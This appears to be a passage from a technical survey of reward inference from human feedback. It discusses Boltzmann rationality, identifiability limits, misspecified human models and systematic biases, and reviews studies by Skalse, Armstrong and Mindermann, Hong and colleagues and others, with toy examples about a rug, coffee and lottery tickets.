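A careless demonstrator often takes the detour regardless of what they want, because it is never terrible, so the robot learns little from it. The comparison removes the detour and forces a choice between two options that differ sharply across the candidates. But a careful demonstrator rarely takes the detour without a reason, so leaving it out discards useful evidence. Starting with demonstrations and moving to comparisons later is therefore good advice only when the person can demonstrate well.

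A robot with the wrong values of β can ask for the wrong kind of feedback and misinterpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues separated these errors by using the correct values only to choose the request or only to interpret the answer. In one simulation, people were very poor at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very good at comparisons (β = 10), while the robot assumed β = 1 for everything. Correct values mattered more for choosing the request, because the robot otherwise didn't take advantage of the comparisons. In another, the robot assumed β = 10 for everything, but the true values were 1 for demonstrations, 0.5 for comparisons and 0.1 for stops. Correct values mattered more for interpreting the answer, because demonstrations were still the right thing to request.

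They also ran a small study with seven people. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned reward functions. The experimenters deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and making the player's marker keep sliding in the same direction unless the player pressed a key. For each reward function, the researchers fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with a β of 1, the fitted β reduced regret for demonstrations (p = 0.02) but made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The improvement was clearest when the robot could choose between the two kinds of feedback (p = 0.0001).

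The analysis covers 35 trials, five from each person. The test seems to have treated them as independent, which would make the p-values too small. The study still shows that β can differ a lot between two kinds of feedback from the same person, but the difficult controls guaranteed some of that difference.

### Six kinds of feedback in larger tasks

Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, compared more kinds of feedback in harder environments. They used six simulated bodies that learn to move, one robot-arm task and three driving tasks. For each, they generated six kinds of artificial feedback:

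- ratings from 1 to 10
- comparisons between two stretches of behaviour
- demonstrations by a trained expert
- corrections, where the expert improves on a given stretch
- descriptions, which give the average reward of a group of similar states and actions
- comparisons between two such descriptions

Each data set contained 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 descriptions. A neural network learned a single reward function from each kind of feedback, rather than a posterior over reward functions, and a new agent then trained on that reward. The researchers repeated this with five data sets.

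Other kinds of feedback matched or beat ordinary comparisons across the environments. The two kinds based on descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations were best in a swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the expert, but in others, including the swimming task and a four-legged walker, all six kinds produced agents that did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

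The success of descriptions is less impressive than it looks, because the simulated person supplies the true average reward for 10,000 small regions of the environment. This is close to giving the robot the reward function itself, and nobody could do it for a real task. The same advantage may explain why descriptions held up best when the researchers added noise, while ratings and comparisons degraded more. A little noise sometimes improved the agents trained on corrections. Metz and colleagues suggest that it kept the network from giving too much weight to pairs that were almost equally good.

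They also found that a learned reward could correlate well with the true one and still produce a poor agent, as happened with the four-legged walker. In a task with a humanoid body, agents performed nearly as well as the expert even though the learned rewards correlated less well with the true one. Correlation on recorded behaviour is therefore a poor test of whether a reward function is good enough to train on.

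Metz and colleagues combined the six kinds of feedback by averaging the outputs of their reward networks. The average did as well as the best single kind for a running cheetah, but for a two-legged walker it was no better than the typical single kind, and sometimes worse. Giving less weight to uncertain networks did not reliably help. In preliminary tests, combining only some of the kinds worked better than combining all of them.

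Averaging is a different operation from the product rule, and the room shows what it can lose. Suppose that one network learns only that the person prefers L to S, and another learns only that they prefer L to N:

| Candidate reward | From L over S | From L over N | Average | Product rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| Rug does not matter | 0.12 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
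| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

Only "protect the rug" explains both preferences well. The product rule raises its probability because one reward function must account for all the evidence, while averaging leaves its probability about where each comparison alone put it. Training one network on all six kinds of feedback, with a separate β for each, would be closer to what Jeon and colleagues proposed. Metz and colleagues did not test this, so the disappointing results for the walker are weak evidence about the product rule.

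## A person whose mistakes are systematic

The Boltzmann formula treats mistakes as random and makes large ones rarer than small ones. But a person's mistakes can be systematic, such as always underestimating how long a job will take. A machine with the wrong model of that person can grow more confident in the wrong reward function the longer it watches. This problem is separate from degeneracy, which remains even when the human model is correct, and more data of the same kind solves neither problem.

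### What unlimited data leaves open

Some changes to the reward function would be undetectable even with an exact model of how a person chooses, including β, and unlimited observations of their behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which ones in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, where the reward of a step can depend on the state, the action and the next state.

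One such change is potential shaping, which attaches a number Φ(s) to each state and alters the reward of every step:

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γ Φ(s′) - Φ(s)

If Φ is 10 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and γ is 0.9, then entering the kitchen adds 9 to the reward, each further step inside subtracts 1, and leaving subtracts 10. After discounting, these amounts cancel for a visit of any length. Shaping lowers the Q-value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it does not affect the choice between actions.

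Another change, redistribution, moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's expected value. In the lottery example, a ticket with a 1% chance of winning a prize worth 5 has an expected value of 0.05. A reward of 0 for winning and about 0.0505 for losing gives the same expected value, so a person would buy tickets equally often with either reward function.

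The kinds of evidence differ in what they leave undetermined, even with unlimited data and a known β:

| Evidence | Changes to the reward that it cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same best actions |
| Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with the same Φ at every starting state, and changes to unreachable steps |
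| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | Changes to impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches | Changes to impossible steps, rescaling, and in some environments other changes that keep rewards in the same order |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the frequency of a person's mistakes shows how far apart two options are in value to them. If a person never errs, their choices show only the order of their preferences. Knowing that they prefer coffee to tea, and tea to nothing, does not show whether they would swap a guaranteed cup of tea for a coin toss between coffee and nothing. The advantage of noisy comparisons depends on people's errors following the Boltzmann formula exactly.

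Ambiguity is harmful only if it changes what the machine does. If the machine plans an optimal policy for the environment where it learned, every kind of evidence in the table is sufficient except error-free comparisons, which can fail when outcomes are uncertain.

Moving to a new environment is harder. If half of all lottery tickets won, a ticket would be worth 2.5 under the first reward function and 0.025 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that evidence that cannot reveal redistribution does not constrain the average reward of any action whose outcome probabilities have changed. This result requires rewards that depend on the next state, because redistribution is impossible when rewards depend only on the current state, as in Ramachandran and Amir's work.

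Most kinds of evidence from a single environment leave similar ambiguities, so adding evidence from other environments should help more than combining different kinds from the same one. This fits what Larian and colleagues later found.

### Reward or irrationality?

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider a machine that has no human model to start from. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skills and biases. The machine already knows the person's policy π in every situation and looks for pairs that satisfy

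p(R) = π

Every possible reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the person's policy π, because a planner can ignore the reward and output π. Watching the person in more situations cannot help identify the reward, since the machine already has π, which specifies what they would do in every situation.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that generates it. Several absurd pairs turn out to be very simple:

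| Planner | Reward function | Explanation of a detour round the rug |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the reward and output π | 0 for everything | The person wants nothing |
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | The person values each step for its own sake |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | -1 for whatever π does, 0 otherwise | The person hates each step and always does what they hate most |
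| Reverse the true planner | The true reward, negated | The person wants to ruin the rug and fails |

Applying the planner to the reward function always yields π, so no pair can be much simpler than π. The first three pairs add only a line or two of code to π, so they are almost as simple as possible. A sensible account of a person would also have to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, irrelevant numbers can influence what people will pay, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity would therefore favour the absurd pairs.

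Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible account is more complex. They support this with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person from one occasion to the next. Complexity depends on the programming language, so they consider only languages in which basic operations, such as negating a function, take little code.

The fourth pair doesn't need the conjecture. Negating both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its opposite. Similarly, in the room with the rug, all the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same if we negate every value and change β from 1 to -1. Bayesian IRL avoids this problem by assuming that β is positive. That is reasonable, but it relies on the belief that people tend to do what is good by their own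 standards, which we can't confirm from their behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person went wrong, so they must share some of these assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that reward inference needs normative assumptions and that the task is to find a small set that works.

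Looking inside the decision process could also help. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and trust the odds, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he will. She makes the same call in both cases, though her reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who examined the algorithm behind her decision could tell whether she had calculated the odds or judged Bob's manner, but only if they knew what its variables meant. If Alice is human, they would need to know what her brain activity represents.

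### Learning the bias from examples

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner using a few assumptions. Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A machine that assumes random mistakes cannot tell whether the student wanted to finish earlier and underestimated the work, or wanted to finish even later and overestimated it.

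"On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference" assumes that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. It also assumes either that the machine knows the person's reward function in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

A neural network represents the planner. When some rewards are known, they train the network on 7000 policies and their rewards, then keep it fixed while inferring the rewards behind another 1000 policies. When none are known, they first train the network to plan like an optimal agent, then adjust the network and the rewards together to fit 8000 policies.

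The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14 × 14 gridworlds. One was optimal and five had biases, such as giving in to a nearby temptation or underestimating the chance of slipping. Each came in a version with Boltzmann noise and one without. Scores show the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum:

| Method | Demonstrators without noise | With noise | All |
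|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes an optimal person | 87 | 47 | 67 |
| Network, assumes a Boltzmann person | 75 | 85 | 80 |
| Network, learns the planner from known rewards | 87 | 92 | 90 |
| Network, learns the planner from a near-optimal start | 87 | 86 | 86 |
| Exact planner, assumes an optimal person | 96 | 48 | 72 |

Learning the planner beat both fixed assumptions on average, but Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using a network instead of an exact planner far outweighs the gain from learning the bias. Their figures support this only for demonstrators without noise. With noise, the exact planner did badly, probably because it assumed an optimal person. A fairer test would have included an exact planner that assumed Boltzmann choice.

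When no rewards were known, the score fell to 3% without the near-optimal start. Yet for the optimal demonstrator, the version without it predicted 72% of actions correctly in new gridworlds, compared with 64% for the version that started near optimal. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's problem that a machine can predict what a person will do and still infer the wrong reward.

### How errors in the model affect the reward

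No human model will be perfect. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how errors in the model affect the inferred reward. They measured the model's error by its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is the average difference between the log probabilities of the person's actions under their real behaviour and under the model. They measured the reward's error by the squared distance between the inferred and true parameters θ.

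Their worst-case result is discouraging. When actions are continuous, then for any set of recorded actions they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes, but whose inferred reward has a squared error of more than half the largest possible.

The construction is highly artificial, though. In the example, a person with one extreme kind of reward is vastly more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny range around the recorded one. Because the range is so narrow, the person's overall behaviour hardly changes, but the recorded action becomes overwhelming evidence for that reward. A real person would have no reason to deviate from the model at precisely the points that end up in the data.

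Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring action probabilities to be strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, as a reward parameter increases, an action that has started to become less likely must not become more likely again. The error then has a simple bound:

average squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

Here c measures how sharply the log probabilities curve. The condition fails in some simple navigation tasks, so it cannot be taken for granted.

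They also bound the divergence for particular biases. If a person discounts the future at rate γ* and the machine assumes γ̃, the divergence is at most

2 |A| Rmax |γ̃ - γ*| / [(1 - γ̃)(1 - γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions and Rmax the largest absolute reward. With four actions, rewards between -1 and 1, and discount factors of 0.95 and 0.9, this gives 80. The divergence could not exceed about 41 in that setting anyway, so the formula shows the direction of the effect without giving a useful guarantee.

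In experiments, more accurate models of the human led to more accurate inferred rewards. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people and people who underestimated randomness in gridworlds. They also had ten people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and the machine had to infer the position of the landing pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate them. As the machine's human model was moved step by step from near-optimal play towards the network's, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

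This is encouraging, but in each experiment the machine had to infer only one number. The human test also used a single imitation of ten players combined, and moving the model towards that imitation was bound to help eventually. The more informative result is that small errors in the model did not cause sudden large errors in the inferred reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) shows that the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds of misspecification, maximum causal entropy tolerates fewer, and the assumption of perfect optimality tolerates none.

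Part of the reason is that a machine using the Boltzmann formula treats the action a person takes most often as the best one. With unlimited data and no restrictions on the reward function, it can therefore find the optimal policy for anyone who takes the best action more often than any other, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. The inference fails when the most common action is a mistake, as happens with a strong systematic bias.

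Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. They show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. Their analysis includes wrong values for parameters such as the discount factor. For example, a careful person with γ = 0.9 chooses a reward of 1 now over a reward of 2 ten steps later, because the later reward is worth only 0.70 to them now. A machine that assumes γ = 0.99 infers that the later reward must be below 1.11, which rules out the true value of 2.

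The two groups' conclusions are compatible because Hong and colleagues' bound covers only cases where the data identify a single reward and action probabilities respond smoothly to it.

### Wrong options and useful mistakes

A machine can also be wrong about which options a person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan study this problem in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). Some of these errors are harmless. For example, adding an option that would be terrible under every candidate reward barely changes the Boltzmann probabilities.

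Other errors reverse the conclusion. Suppose the coffee machine is broken and a person picks tea over milk. The machine watching them considers two candidates:

| Candidate reward | Coffee | Tea | Milk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants caffeine | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Avoids caffeine | -4 | -2 | 0 |

With β = 1 and equal prior probabilities, the correct posterior probability of "wants caffeine" is 0.88. If the machine does not account for the milk and treats coffee as available, it infers that the person turned down coffee for something weaker, and assigns a probability of 0.88 to "avoids caffeine".

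A machine with the right model of a person's irrationality can learn more from that person than from an optimal expert, according to Hong and colleagues' summary of *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan. The paper gives an example with two rewards near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one.

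The same example shows the danger of getting the bias wrong. Suppose falling into the hole has a value of −20 and the chance of falling is really 50%, but an optimist thinks it is 5%. If the optimist goes for the reward, a machine that accounts for the optimism infers that the reward is worth at least 1.05, while one that assumes accurate beliefs infers that it is worth at least 20.

### Two repairs to the Boltzmann model

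Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, address the problem of near-identical options. Their model divides the weight of each option by its total similarity to all the options, including itself:

P(c | r) ∝ exp(β v(c)) / Σ s(c, c′)

The similarity s is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. With two identical cups of coffee and one of tea, each coffee gets half the weight of the tea, so someone who likes both drinks equally picks coffee half the time instead of two thirds. Similarly, two almost identical robot paths don't count as separate plans. In a user study, the model fit people's choices of trajectory better than the Boltzmann formula did. Bobu and colleagues also applied it to demonstrations that people gave to a robot arm. The modeller still has to decide which features make two trajectories similar.

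Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, address repeated mistakes. Instead of assuming a new noisy choice at each step, they assume that a person has a whole policy, with better policies more likely:

P(π | r) ∝ exp(β × expected total reward of π)

The person then keeps acting on that policy, so a mistake made once is likely to recur. Suppose someone walks straight across the rug on five separate days. If each crossing is an independent choice with β = 1, the odds favour "rug does not matter" over "protect the rug" by about 1.3 million to one. If the person formed a fixed habit on the first day, the other four crossings add no evidence, and the odds are only 17 to one.

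The habit model is more cautious, but it learns too slowly from someone who does reconsider each day. Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on people playing a version of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. It predicted their behaviour about as well as models trained to imitate people, while using far less human data. The game's reward was already known, so this is evidence that the model predicts people well, but only indirect evidence that it would infer their rewards correctly.

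### Learning from several imperfect people

A more recent method, from *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), requires only an upper limit, ε, on how much value each demonstrator loses compared with the best policy, not a formula for mistakes. The machine keeps every reward function under which all the demonstrators stay within their limits.

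The room shows how this can work even if nobody behaves optimally. Suppose two people share the same reward function. One crosses the rug and the other stays put. Their losses under each candidate are:

| Candidate reward | Loss from crossing | Loss from staying put |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the rug | 3 | 2 |
| Rug does not matter | 0 | 3 |
| Protect the rug, goal worthless | 4 | 0 |

If the first person loses at most 3 and the second at most 2, only "protect the rug" remains. The machine can then work out that the detour is best, although neither person took it.

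Kim and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the demonstrations are varied enough to rule out the alternatives, the machine can recover the rewards that make the optimal policy best, even without seeing a near-optimal demonstrator. They also construct cases where the error bound for their own method shrinks towards zero while maximum-entropy and ranking methods keep a fixed error. They report better results than these baselines in a gridworld and in fine-tuning a language model.

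The result depends on the limits. If the limit on the first person's loss were 2, the machine would rule out "protect the rug" and have no candidates left. If it allowed a loss of 4, "goal worthless" would remain possible. To set the limits, someone has to know how badly each person performs by their own standards. That is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, though weaker than a complete model of how people make mistakes.

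### Aims that no Markov reward expresses

A machine that knows a person's biases perfectly can still fail if its reward functions cannot express what the person wants. Most of the methods so far use Markov rewards, which score each step regardless of what happened earlier. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that Markov rewards cannot express some aims.

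For example, suppose a robot passes through two rooms and can leave the light on or off in each. Its owner is equally happy with any result except both lights being off. If on-on and on-off must have the same total reward, the second light can't affect the total. If on-on and off-on must also have the same total, the first light can't affect it either. Off-off then has the same total reward as the other results, although the owner objects to it.

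A Markov reward can still rank off-off last by rewarding each light separately, but it then ranks on-on above the other two acceptable results. This may be good enough if the owner only wants to avoid off-off. If leaving both lights on wastes electricity, the robot will waste it even though one light would be acceptable.

A reward that depends on history solves the problem. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (Topper, Velasquez and Atia, 2024) represents such rewards as reward machines, which have a small number of memory states. In one of the paper's gridworlds, reaching the office earns a reward only if the agent is carrying coffee. Combining the memory state with the agent's location produces an ordinary MDP, so the Boltzmann likelihood still applies. The demonstrations must include what the expert encountered earlier as well as the current state and action.

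An average of several reward machines has no obvious meaning, so Topper and colleagues search for the most probable one instead of the posterior mean. In three gridworlds, agents trained on the inferred reward matched or beat the noisy simulated expert. In the hardest gridworld, where one coffee machine makes stronger coffee worth twice as much, the agents earned 2.0 per episode, compared with 1.37 for the expert. Topper and colleagues specified the number of memory states and the possible reward values in advance. Even these small problems had millions of candidate reward machines.
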